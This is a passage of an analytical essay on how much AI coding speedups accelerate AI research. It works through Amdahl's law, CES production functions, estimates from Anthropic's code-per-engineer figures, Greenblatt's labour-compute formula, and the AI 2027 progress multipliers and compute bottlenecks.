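The largest gain comes from flexible priorities. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a company that divides its experiment compute among several teams, with one team's experiments running while another writes code. If the most important team had all the compute instead of a fifth of it, it might go only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would often be idle or doing less useful work while the team coded. With nearly instant coding, the team could start a new experiment soon after the last one finished, and might go five times as fast. The company as a whole would gain less, because its other teams would have to wait.

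Kokotajlo and Lifland combined the five estimates into a speedup of 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of the five ranges (about 2.1 for a range of 1.5 to 3) gives the same 5.8. The published range also follows if each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent. But the same people made all five estimates with similar ideas about how research works, so the estimates could easily all be too high or all be too low. Multiplying the lowest values gives a speedup of 1.9, and multiplying the highest gives 18.

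The forecasters said their real uncertainty was wider than the calculated range. They had left out some benefits, including the AI's help with choosing experiments and building better training environments. They might also have missed some bottlenecks, and the time people need to think and plan could limit progress sooner than they expected. They settled on 5 partly because the same method had given an implausible 417 for the superhuman AI researcher.

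A survey they cited suggests that the correction should perhaps be larger. In it, five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how much faster AI progress would be if everyone had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast. Their direct answers averaged about 5. They also estimated the separate effects of changes such as better debugging and smaller experiments, and the products of those estimates averaged 14. If multiplying separate gains exaggerates the effect of a superhuman coder by the same proportion, 5.8 becomes about 2.1, which is close to what Amdahl's law gives if coding takes half the time. This correction is speculative, because only five people answered and the question was about a more powerful workforce. Starting from a multiplier of 2.1 instead of 5 would add about sixteen weeks to the forecast.

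## When faster tasks make up for slower ones

Amdahl's law assumes that research requires coding and other work in fixed proportions. Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder depends on changing those proportions. Economists study such changes with production functions, formulas that give output from the amounts of each input. One number in a production function determines whether inputs can replace each other easily, with difficulty or not at all.

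### The uplift formula

The usual choice is a function with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Divide a researcher's work into code, C, and everything else, N, each measured as a multiple of its level before AI. Output, on the same scale, is

Y = [β × C^ρ + (1 − β) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here β is the share of time that coding took before AI, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose that an hour of coding now yields g times as much code, that AI helps with nothing else, and that researchers divide their hours so as to get the most research done. The ratio of code to other work then rises by a factor of g^σ. If σ is 0, the ratio doesn't change at all. If σ is 1, people code for the same share of the week as before and get g times as much code. Kwa gives the resulting uplift in a researcher's whole output as

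U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ = 0, both exponents become −1, and the formula reduces to U = 1/((1 − β) + β/g). This is Amdahl's law, with β as the share of the work that speeds up and g as its speedup.

When σ = 1, the outer exponent would be 1/0, so we need a limit to find the value. If σ = 1 + ε, with ε very small, then g^ε is close to 1 + ε ln g and the bracket is close to 1 + εβ ln g. Raising the bracket to the power 1/ε gives e^(β ln g), or g^β. Economists call this case Cobb–Douglas. We used this formula earlier to calculate that eight times as much code gives √8 times as much research.

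An intermediate case is σ = 0.5, for a researcher who used to spend half their time coding and now codes 100 times as fast. The bracket is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.55, so the speedup is 0.55^(−2) = 3.31. The researcher now spends 9% of the week coding and produces 18 times as much code and 1.8 times as much of everything else. Under Amdahl's law, the researcher would produce 1.98 times as much of both.

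| Elasticity σ | Researcher uplift if coding is 10 times as fast | If coding is 100 times as fast | Limit as coding time falls to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.03 | 2.42 | 2.52 |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 3.31 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 2.69 | 5.33 | 16 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.16 | 10 | none |
| 1.5 | 4.33 | 30.3 | none |
| 2 | 5.5 | 50.5 | none |

These figures all assume β = 0.5. For any σ below 1, the speedup still has a ceiling, equal to 1/(1 − β) raised to the power 1/(1 − σ). The ceiling rises quickly with σ, from 2 at σ = 0 to 16 at σ = 0.75 and 1,024 at σ = 0.9. People who disagree about whether slow work limits AI research may therefore agree that a ceiling exists and disagree only about whether σ is, say, 0.3 or 0.8.

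The elasticity makes little difference when the speedup is small. At a tenfold coding speedup, moving σ from 0.5 to 1 raises a researcher's uplift from 2.3 to 3.2. At a hundredfold speedup, the same change triples the uplift. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed coding 100 times as fast and a multiplier of 5. If everything apart from coding, including the wait for experiments, counts as the other half of the work, those figures correspond to a σ of about 0.72.

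The assumption that the elasticity is constant matters for forecasts. People make the easiest substitutions first, so an elasticity that fits a tenfold speedup may be too high for a thousandfold one. For example, cutting vegetables smaller shortens the roasting, but even finely chopped vegetables need some time in the oven.

### Davidson's model of partial automation

Forecasters were using these functions well before they had data on AI-written code. Davidson (2023), in *Takeoff speeds report*, modelled a gradual change from software research in which humans do every cognitive task to research in which AI does them all. When AI does a fraction f of the tasks, the total input to research is

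I = L^(1−f) × A^f

where L is human labour and A is AI labour. Davidson weighted each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020.

This is a Cobb–Douglas function, so each input's growth is weighted by its share of the tasks. Davidson supposed that AI labour doubles every year while human research effort grows by 25%. AI's contribution, f × 100%, exceeds that 25% once AI does more than a quarter of the tasks. Davidson thought the true threshold was higher, perhaps 35%, largely because the tasks AI can't do would hold back the rest.

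Davidson represented that drag with a CES function with an elasticity below 1. The tasks that AI has taken over then count for less and less as AI does more of them, so research keeps accelerating only if AI also takes over new tasks quickly enough to compensate.

Davidson applied the same approach to the world economy and found that unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold if technology and physical capital, such as machines and buildings, stayed fixed. The CES function gives this limit if cognitive labour and capital each have a weight of one half and ρ is −0.5, because 0.5^(−2) = 4.

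A ρ of −0.5 is equivalent to a σ of two thirds, which gives the uplift formula a ceiling of 8 instead of 4. The ceilings differ because a researcher whose coding gets faster can move hours to the slow work, while a firm with more thinkers can't turn their extra thought directly into machines. Compute for experiments is more like machines than like a researcher's hours.

### What eight times as much code implies

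A forecaster needs both σ and g to use the formula directly, and nobody outside Anthropic has measured either for the company's staff. In July 2026, Kwa worked backwards from the amount of code merged per contributor, which Anthropic had published.

Anthropic reports that code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, as the models began to work alone for longer. Kwa puts code per engineer at 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another. Including 2021–2023 hardly matters, since output was flat from 2021 to 2024.

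The rise in code output, M, isn't the same as the coding speedup g, because people change how long they spend coding. If coding goes ten times as fast and people spend half as long on it, they produce five times as much code. In the CES model, the quantities are related by

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, a researcher's uplift is 2.75 at σ = 0.5, 2.83 at σ = 1 and 2.91 at σ = 2. The estimate changes little because σ affects it in two opposing ways.

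Suppose code is a poor substitute for other work, with σ = 0.5. Researchers would respond to faster coding by spending less time on it, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if coding had become about 23 times as fast. Coding would then take 17% of their time instead of half. If code is instead a good substitute, with σ = 2, researchers would spend 83% of their time on it, and a coding speedup of only 4.8 would be enough. A low elasticity makes a given coding speedup less valuable, but it also implies that the speedup behind the eightfold increase in code must have been larger.

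How nearly the two effects cancel depends on M. Around σ = 1, Kwa shows that raising σ by a small amount changes ln U by that amount multiplied by

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M]

This is zero when ln M = 2, or M is about 7.4, and only 0.02 at M = 8. The published figure falls almost exactly where the elasticity doesn't matter, which Kwa calls a coincidence.

The eightfold rise also rules out σ = 0, if researchers divide their time sensibly. Under Amdahl's law, extra code is useless without a matching amount of other work. Even with instant coding, researchers who used to code half the time could only double their other work and so use only twice as much code, but they produced eight times as much. Very low positive elasticities are hard to believe too. At σ = 0.3, coding would have to be about 114 times as fast and take only 3.5% of researchers' time. Kwa considers it reasonable that coding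 was less than 23 times as fast and took more than 17% of the time, which implies a σ of at least 0.5.

That is evidence against the strict form of Amdahl's law, but it depends on people choosing well. Someone sure that code can't replace other research work could read the same figures as proof that Anthropic's staff write much more code than their research needs.

The estimate is also much more sensitive to β than to σ. Kwa set β to 0.5, roughly the median of what people considered reasonable, and admits to substantial uncertainty. At σ = 1, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 1.9 if coding used to take 30% of the time and 4.3 if it took 70%. On Brooks's old schedule, where coding takes a sixth of a software project, the uplift is only 1.4.

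### Objections to the estimate

The assumptions and conclusions are Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with them. Kwa also lists several reasons the true uplift could be below 2.

AI may write more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial with AI tools from early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by the central figure of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4. Kwa also considers that AI probably speeds up routine code more than the code on which important results depend. In one version of this model, AI makes routine code 22.6 times as fast but high-stakes code only 2.8 times as fast. That change alone lowers the researcher's uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66, and correcting for the extra lines as well lowers it to between 1.84 and 2.08.

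Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than about a twofold rise. AI already wrote most of the company's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and later models don't seem much wordier.

People also write code that helps research very little and that they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. A CES function with a low σ already assumes that extra code is worth less and less, so the objection applies only to code whose value falls faster than the function assumes, or that people shouldn't have spent time on at all.

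That second possibility is a separate objection to the calculation, which assumes that people code until another hour of coding would help research no more than an hour of something else. They may code beyond that point because coding with AI can be more fun than the alternatives, or because company policy or convenience favours it. Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI gets faster, while wordiness should stay closer to a constant factor.

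Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, found a twofold researcher uplift plausible but thought that Kwa had concluded too much from a single measure. Rush estimated that the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value. The Cobb–Douglas formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6.

Rush's numbers are as much a guess as the ones they replace, but Anthropic has since published some evidence about quality. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary, explains that the study also compared AI-written and human-written code from the same person, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Colleagues deleted or reversed the two kinds at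 similar rates.

So the extra code doesn't seem to be unusually faulty. That is weak evidence that anyone needed it, because a working dashboard that nobody looks at can stay in a codebase for years.

The estimate may also be too low. If AI made non-coding work even 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's Cobb–Douglas figure would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 is a compromise between upward and downward corrections, and the wordiness correction is based on ten developers using tools that are now very old.

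### Forty-five times as much code

Anthropic's next figure was far higher. In October 2026, the news site Infobae reported, citing the company's IPO filing, that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The last three columns of this table are a new calculation that applies Kwa's formulas to a 45-fold rise, again with β = 0.5.

| Elasticity σ | 8 times the code: coding speedup | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift | 45 times the code: coding speedup | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
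|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 | 550 | 4% | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 32% | 2.80 | 116 | 19% | 4.9 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 | 45 | 50% | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 70% | 2.86 | 27 | 84% | 9.6 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 23 | 96% | 12.2 |

The estimate is no longer robust to the elasticity σ, because the coincidence that made σ unimportant lasted about one quarter. Raising σ from 0.5 to 2 now more than triples the uplift, whereas before it increased the uplift by 6%. Near σ = 1, the uplift is about 40 times as sensitive to σ as it was at M = 8.

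Data on how researchers spend their time could replace the guess about σ, because each row of the table implies a different share of time for coding. If coding still takes at least 17% of their time, as Kwa thought reasonable in July, then σ is at least 0.68 and the uplift is at least 4.8.

Wilmers and colleagues describe a company where human attention has become the bottleneck, though they don't settle the matter. By August, AI agents in sessions started by employees worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports from the study that 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person. Technical staff who don't manage anyone spent 16% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Both findings fit an elasticity below 1, where people move their hours away from the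 work that has become fast. But according to Park, the company also tripled in size over the year, which alone would create more meetings.

The waiting time is weaker evidence of a bottleneck than it looks. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) points out that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs far less than an idle engineer, so a company might sensibly leave most of its agents waiting.

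Hochstein also cites an estimate that reading a week of agent output in engineering and research would take 424 hours, when a week has 168. Engineers can't be reading it all, so they must be replacing some of their own checking with something else. As a partial substitute for human review, Anthropic has Claude review every proposed code change before it can merge. When the company ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

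Such arrangements also make it harder to separate coding from other work. An engineer who spends the day answering questions from agents and skimming their work is coding all day or hardly at all, depending on the definition. Based on the table, the uplift would be near 12 if this work counts as coding and below 4 if it doesn't.

The 45 itself is open to doubt. Code per engineer grew by a factor of 1.4 from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then apparently by a factor of more than 5 in the next three months. A rise in the share of code written by AI can't explain much of that, because the share was already above 80% in May, according to Anthropic, and Ducellier (2026), in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, put it at 90% in October. Even if researchers did nothing but code, each hour of coding would have to yield 22.5 times as much code as before, which is about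 the most Kwa was willing to believe in July. Either coding became dramatically faster over the summer, or a typical line of code became less valuable, or the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

The number of commits (saved bundles of changes) per engineer grew more slowly. Park puts it at 5.1 times its December 2025 level. If commits had already risen 2.5-fold by then, as lines of code had, they would now be about 13 times their old level. A 13-fold rise gives a researcher uplift of 3.1 at σ = 0.5, 3.6 at σ = 1 and 4.2 at σ = 2. The comparison is rough because commits vary in size and the two measures may not cover the same months.

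The 45-fold figure is harder to explain away than the eightfold one. To bring the eightfold estimate below a twofold uplift, a sceptic had to argue that a new line of code was worth about half as much as an old one. With 45 times as much code, a new line would have to be worth less than about a tenth as much. If Rush's discount still applied and only a third of the code counted, the uplift would be between 3.2 and 4.7.

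## Experiment compute as a limit on faster researchers

Even if AI took over every part of a researcher's job, an AI company would still need chips to run the experiments that test its ideas. It could add researchers by copying software, but it couldn't get more chips that way.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. AI researchers also need compute to run on. OpenAI says the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in about the first half of 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that 5% of a company's compute would be enough for all its superhuman AI researchers. If these AI researchers need much more than that, less compute will be left to test their ideas.

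### From faster researchers to faster progress

In April 2026, Greenblatt published a formula for this limit in an essay for Redwood Research. If everyone at a company worked X times as fast and had X times the experiment compute, research would go X times as fast, like a film played at higher speed. If only the staff speed up, the gain is smaller. Greenblatt estimates it as

software progress = (serial labour acceleration)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

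with each quantity measured as a multiple of its level without AI help. The exponents add up to 1, so multiplying both inputs by X multiplies progress by X.

If staff work four times as fast and compute stays the same, software progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.15. The third of AI progress that comes from larger training runs continues at its usual rate, so overall AI progress speeds up by a factor of 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75.

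Doubling the rate of software progress requires a labour acceleration of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. Doubling the rate of all AI progress requires software progress to be 2.5 times as fast, because 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2, which requires a labour acceleration of about 5.3.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. The table applies the same arithmetic to each.

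| Exponent on labour | Software progress with fourfold labour acceleration | AI progress overall | Labour acceleration that doubles software progress | Labour acceleration that doubles AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 2.15 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.65 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

A 45-fold rise in code implies researcher uplifts of 3.7 to 12.2. With the middle exponent, those uplifts would make AI progress between 1.7 and 3 times as fast.

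Company budgets give a rough check on the exponent. Cunningham and colleagues explain that if a company spends its money well, the exponent on each input equals that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With an exponent of one third, doubling AI progress would require speeding up labour almost 16-fold. But one third is probably too low for serial labour acceleration, because budgets reflect the value of hiring more people, and making the existing staff faster is worth more.

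The formula is also a Cobb–Douglas function, so it has no ceiling. Greenblatt trusts it only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. If labour and compute instead had an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, with the same weights, a fourfold labour acceleration would make software progress 1.7 times as fast. A thirtyfold acceleration would make it only 2.1 times as fast, compared with 6.5 times under Greenblatt's formula, and no acceleration could make it more than about 2.2 times as fast.

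### The Mythos Preview survey

Greenblatt wrote the essay in response to a figure in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. Anthropic had asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them compared with using no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. Anthropic took this result seriously and considered it consistent with its own experience of the model.

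It nevertheless estimated that this sped up its overall progress by a factor of less than 2. It gave compute as one reason, since researchers have to test promising ideas at scale. Doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift that staff reported, which suggests an uplift of about 40 times.

Anthropic didn't publish the calculation, but the two figures imply an exponent on labour of about 0.25, if 4 and 40 are serial labour accelerations and a third of progress comes from larger training runs. That is below the lowest value Greenblatt considered plausible. Under the same assumptions, AI progress at the company would have been about 1.3 times as fast as without AI.

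Greenblatt disputed both figures. He couldn't tell what "productivity uplift" meant, because Anthropic hadn't published the question or explained how much thought people gave to their answers. If it meant serial labour acceleration, he thought a factor of 4 very unlikely. He guessed about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, and believed that well-informed employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. By his formula, a 1.55-fold acceleration would make AI progress about 1.2 times as fast.

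Staff could honestly report a much higher figure if they compared the past week's work with how long the same work would have taken without AI. But without AI they would have chosen different work and skipped tasks that were worth doing only because AI made them quick. The average of personal speedups can also exceed the company's speedup if everyone's faster work has to wait for the same chips.

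Anthropic itself reported some evidence of such a gap. In the first weeks of use, staff credited the model with several major research contributions. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. In a separate survey of 18 people, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

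Forecasts depend heavily on whether the figure is 1.55 or 4. Greenblatt said that if he came to believe it was 4, his median forecast for the arrival of an Automated Coder (an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers) would shorten from four years to about 1.3 years. Most of that change would come from learning that AI was already more capable than he had thought, and only a little from expecting faster progress afterwards.

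Greenblatt also thought that a fortyfold serial labour acceleration would do far more than double AI progress. Under his formula, a 5.3-fold acceleration would be enough to double it, and his understanding was that the AI Futures Model would require about eightfold. Anthropic's estimate could still be right if a 40 in its survey corresponds to a much smaller serial labour acceleration. But Anthropic uses a doubling of progress as a threshold in its risk assessments, so Greenblatt wanted the company to publish its model or have outsiders review it.

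By the autumn, the figure of 4 looked less extreme. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which corresponds to a labour acceleration of about 3.7 in Greenblatt's formula. With an exponent of 0.25, the acceleration would be about 18, higher than any of the uplifts calculated from the 45-fold rise in code. This is some evidence for the higher exponent, but all these figures are rough.

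### Three estimates behind the multiplier of 25

The same problem arises on a larger scale in AI 2027, where superhuman AI researchers do all the research but training compute stays fixed. Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three ways of estimating the progress multiplier.

Kokotajlo and Lifland first extended the list of gains behind the fivefold estimate for a superhuman coder, adding further gains from flexible priorities, better debugging and smaller experiments. They also expected research taste to improve by a factor of 2 to 8 because so many AIs would be thinking, and by another factor of 1.5 to 5 because each would be better. The midpoints of all the ranges multiply to about 74, not counting the coder's factor of 5. Their simulation gave a factor of 417, with a 90% range of 130 to 1,900, and they decided that this "feels too high". One problem with multiplying such gains is that they overlap.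 For example, stopping a failed experiment early saves much less compute if the AI has already made the experiment small.

Their second method began with an ordinary company and changed it one step at a time.

| Change to the company | Effect on software progress | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 | Polls about having less compute |
| There are 30 times as many researchers | 3 | A list of what the extra researchers could do |
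| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 | A survey of eight friends at AI companies |
| The AIs are less diverse than people | 0.25 to 0.95 | A guess |
| All four together | 26 (90% range 8 to 139) | |

The figure of 7 depends most directly on compute. People who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of their own working time. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 0.6 times their usual speed with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 0.4, because research at the leading companies needs more compute, and extrapolated to 0.22 for a thirtieth of the compute. Thirty times 0.22 is 6.6, which they rounded up to 7.

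That is very close to the 6.5 from Greenblatt's formula, but the adjustment from 0.6 to 0.4 is a judgement and has a large effect. A similar extrapolation gives about 14 with the original 0.6 and about 3 with 0.2, the lowest of the six answers.

The poll also gives reason to doubt that the exponents are constant. The same six people thought that ten times as much compute would make them only 1.18 times as fast. In a Cobb–Douglas function, someone who works at 0.6 times their normal speed with a tenth of the compute should work at 1.67 times that speed with ten times as much. When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, losing compute slows researchers much more than gaining it speeds them up. Six answers are very little evidence, but they suggest that very fast researchers would gain less than the formula predicts.

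For the third method, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the average answer of about 5 from the five AI company employees, whose interviews appear in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). They doubled this to get the speedup of software alone, because they attributed about half of progress to training compute. They then multiplied by the same 2.5 for better researchers, which gave 24, with a 90% range of 5 to 112. If only a third of progress comes from training compute, as Greenblatt thinks, the result is about 18.

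Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the second and third methods agreed so well, and they settled on 25. The agreement is weaker than it looks, partly because both methods include the 2.5 from the same eight friends. For a company with 30 copies of everyone at 30 times the speed, the second method gives 7 × 3 = 21, while the interviews imply about 10. The final results are close because Kokotajlo and Lifland applied the penalty for less diverse AIs, which roughly halves the multiplier, only in the second method. Applying it in the third as well would have given about 12.

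The later multipliers of 250 and 2,000 build on the earlier multiplier of 25. If that multiplier were 12 and the later ones fell in proportion, getting from superhuman coder to artificial superintelligence would take about eighteen months instead of ten.

### What the five researchers expected

In March 2024, the interviewers asked the five researchers to imagine a fully automated company with 900 times its usual labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the AI copies would have separate chips to run on. The researchers estimated how much faster one of their past projects would have gone, and how long several years of normal progress would take.

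| Researcher | Speedup of a past project | 3 years of normal progress takes | 10 years takes | Other periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 2 years | 4 to 5 years | 30 years takes 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | – | – | 5 years takes 1.5 |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | – | – | 60 years takes 3 |
| 4 | 10 times | 0.3 years | 3 to 4 years | – |
| 5 | – | 1 year | 1 to 2 years | – |

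Most of them said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already queuing for compute, so extra labour wouldn't produce an enormous speedup. Another listed many possible improvements, from network design to the choice of data, but said that testing each one would still take compute.

The answers also differ on whether the constraint would tighten over time. Researcher 4 expected three years of progress to come ten times as fast, but ten years of progress only about three times as fast. This would happen if the AIs quickly used up the improvements that needed little compute and then had to wait for more chips. Researchers 1 and 5 expected larger speedups over longer periods. One interviewee thought that a new paradigm, comparable to the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), would probably arrive within three to ten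 years and give the extra researchers much more to explore.

None of the five interviewees expected limited compute to stop progress from speeding up. They mentioned work that needs little compute, such as fine-tuning existing models for special purposes and building better software around them. One suggested having the AIs produce high-quality research as training data for their successors. Forethought found the interviewees through its own professional networks and considered their views most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

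### Whether AI companies can substitute labour for compute

Five opinions can't determine the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) instead uses data on what companies did, with 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies respond to a 1% change in relative prices by changing their ratio of compute to staff by more than 1%, the elasticity is above 1 and the two inputs are good substitutes.

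The elasticity determines whether software progress can keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an elasticity below 1 means that compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if each improvement made the next proportional improvement easier to find. In that case, human researchers alone could set off the same acceleration, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

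Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity in two ways and got opposite answers. When they measured compute as raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58. Because researchers may need bigger experiments as the leading models grow, they also measured compute as the number of training runs of about the size of the leading models that it could support. These runs became more expensive even relative to wages, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour would add nothing without more of these experiments. That is a stricter limit than Amdahl's law, which still allows some gain from speeding up part of the work.

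| Version of the analysis | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but the estimate of 0.89 falls below 1, the threshold that separates good substitutes from poor ones.

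The second version has a more serious weakness, which is that it assumes research compute was always a third of training compute. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they took this ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments at the same value for every company in every year, so all the variation in the estimate comes from headcount and prices. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed.

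According to the later figure, OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute on experiments, which would be nine times as much as it used on final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research compute. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the elasticity as long as the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They propose that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. Since human labour is expensive, companies could use AI labour instead. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

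### Whether experiments have to grow with the models

The two elasticities differ because they are based on different assumptions about the size of a useful experiment. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed for this reason. The limited data suggest that software alone can't sustain an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they have to.

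Some techniques seem to work only at scale. One researcher Forethought interviewed gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2, so even a thousand small experiments might not have shown its value.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms cut the compute needed for initial training by a factor of 2.5 a year for the leading models, but by only 1.5 a year for small ones. Over five years, those rates would produce a 98-fold gain for the leading models and less than an eightfold gain for small ones. Researchers who tested the same ideas only on small models would have seen only a small part of the benefit. They might still have picked the right ideas if those that helped most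 at large scale also helped a little at small scale.

Whitfill and Wu's model multiplies the number of frontier-sized experiments by a factor x, which measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller ones. Someone who can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size has an x of 1,000. If x never changes, it has no effect on whether an explosion is possible. But if AI researchers get better at extrapolating, x rises, and the same chips provide the equivalent of more frontier-sized experiments, even when labour can't otherwise replace compute.

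### Getting more from each experiment

The main reply to the compute objection is based on research taste, which includes extrapolation. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that without better taste, faster researchers would soon face sharply diminishing returns because hardware is limited and experiments take time. Their multipliers rise past 25 because they expect AI to choose experiments much better than people do.

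Their evidence is the survey of eight friends, whose median estimate was 3.25 for better choice of experiments alone. The median for researchers who were better in every respect was 6.25, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected about 4. The survey can't measure how far taste could improve beyond that of the best people.

The five interviewees disagreed about how much researchers could gain by choosing experiments better. One thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case choosing better could make a very large difference. Others expected little gain. One of them said that many people are already excellent at choosing experiments, and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can become. Better judgment also can't make a small experiment reveal an effect that appears only in large models.

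AI's research taste was still a weakness in early 2026, though it was improving. Staff who assessed Mythos Preview for Anthropic listed taste among its main shortcomings compared with a human researcher. Outside testers gave the model an unpublished machine learning problem that depended on five key insights. It rediscovered four, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test the same four. They also reported that Mythos Preview judged the quality of its ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The problem had an unusually clear measure of success and fairly quick feedback, so it was easier to automate than much of AI research.

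## Steps that must happen in order

More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they don't make a single experiment finish sooner if each of its computations has to wait for the one before. Trammell points out that only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten that sequence of computations. A company can't avoid the sequence by testing every possible setting of a model's parameters at once, because there are far too many settings even to store. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings.

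Training a new leading model is one of the longest sequences of dependent steps in AI research, and in early 2025 it took about three months. Researchers who worked 50 times as fast as humans, like those at the hypothetical AutomatedCorp, would wait almost 14 years of their own time for a 100-day run.

### Retraining

Many improvements to AI software help only after a company has trained a model with them. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, Davidson examined whether this would stop AI progress from accelerating.

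Davidson measures acceleration by how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of progress doubles. The central estimate is five, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten. Retraining adds a second stage to each cycle, since the company has to improve the software and then train a model with it. For the cycle to go twice as fast, both stages must take half as long. The company can halve the training time by giving up one doubling of training efficiency, using it to train an equally capable model with half the compute. The pace of progress then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The proportional delay is much larger in the most extreme forecasts than in moderate ones, because a company that would otherwise have needed only one doubling now needs two.

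This argument requires training runs to keep getting shorter, but so far they have been getting longer. The research organisation Epoch AI found that training time for the leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch expects the trend to end around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile. A company that started later, with better chips and algorithms, would get a better model by the same date.

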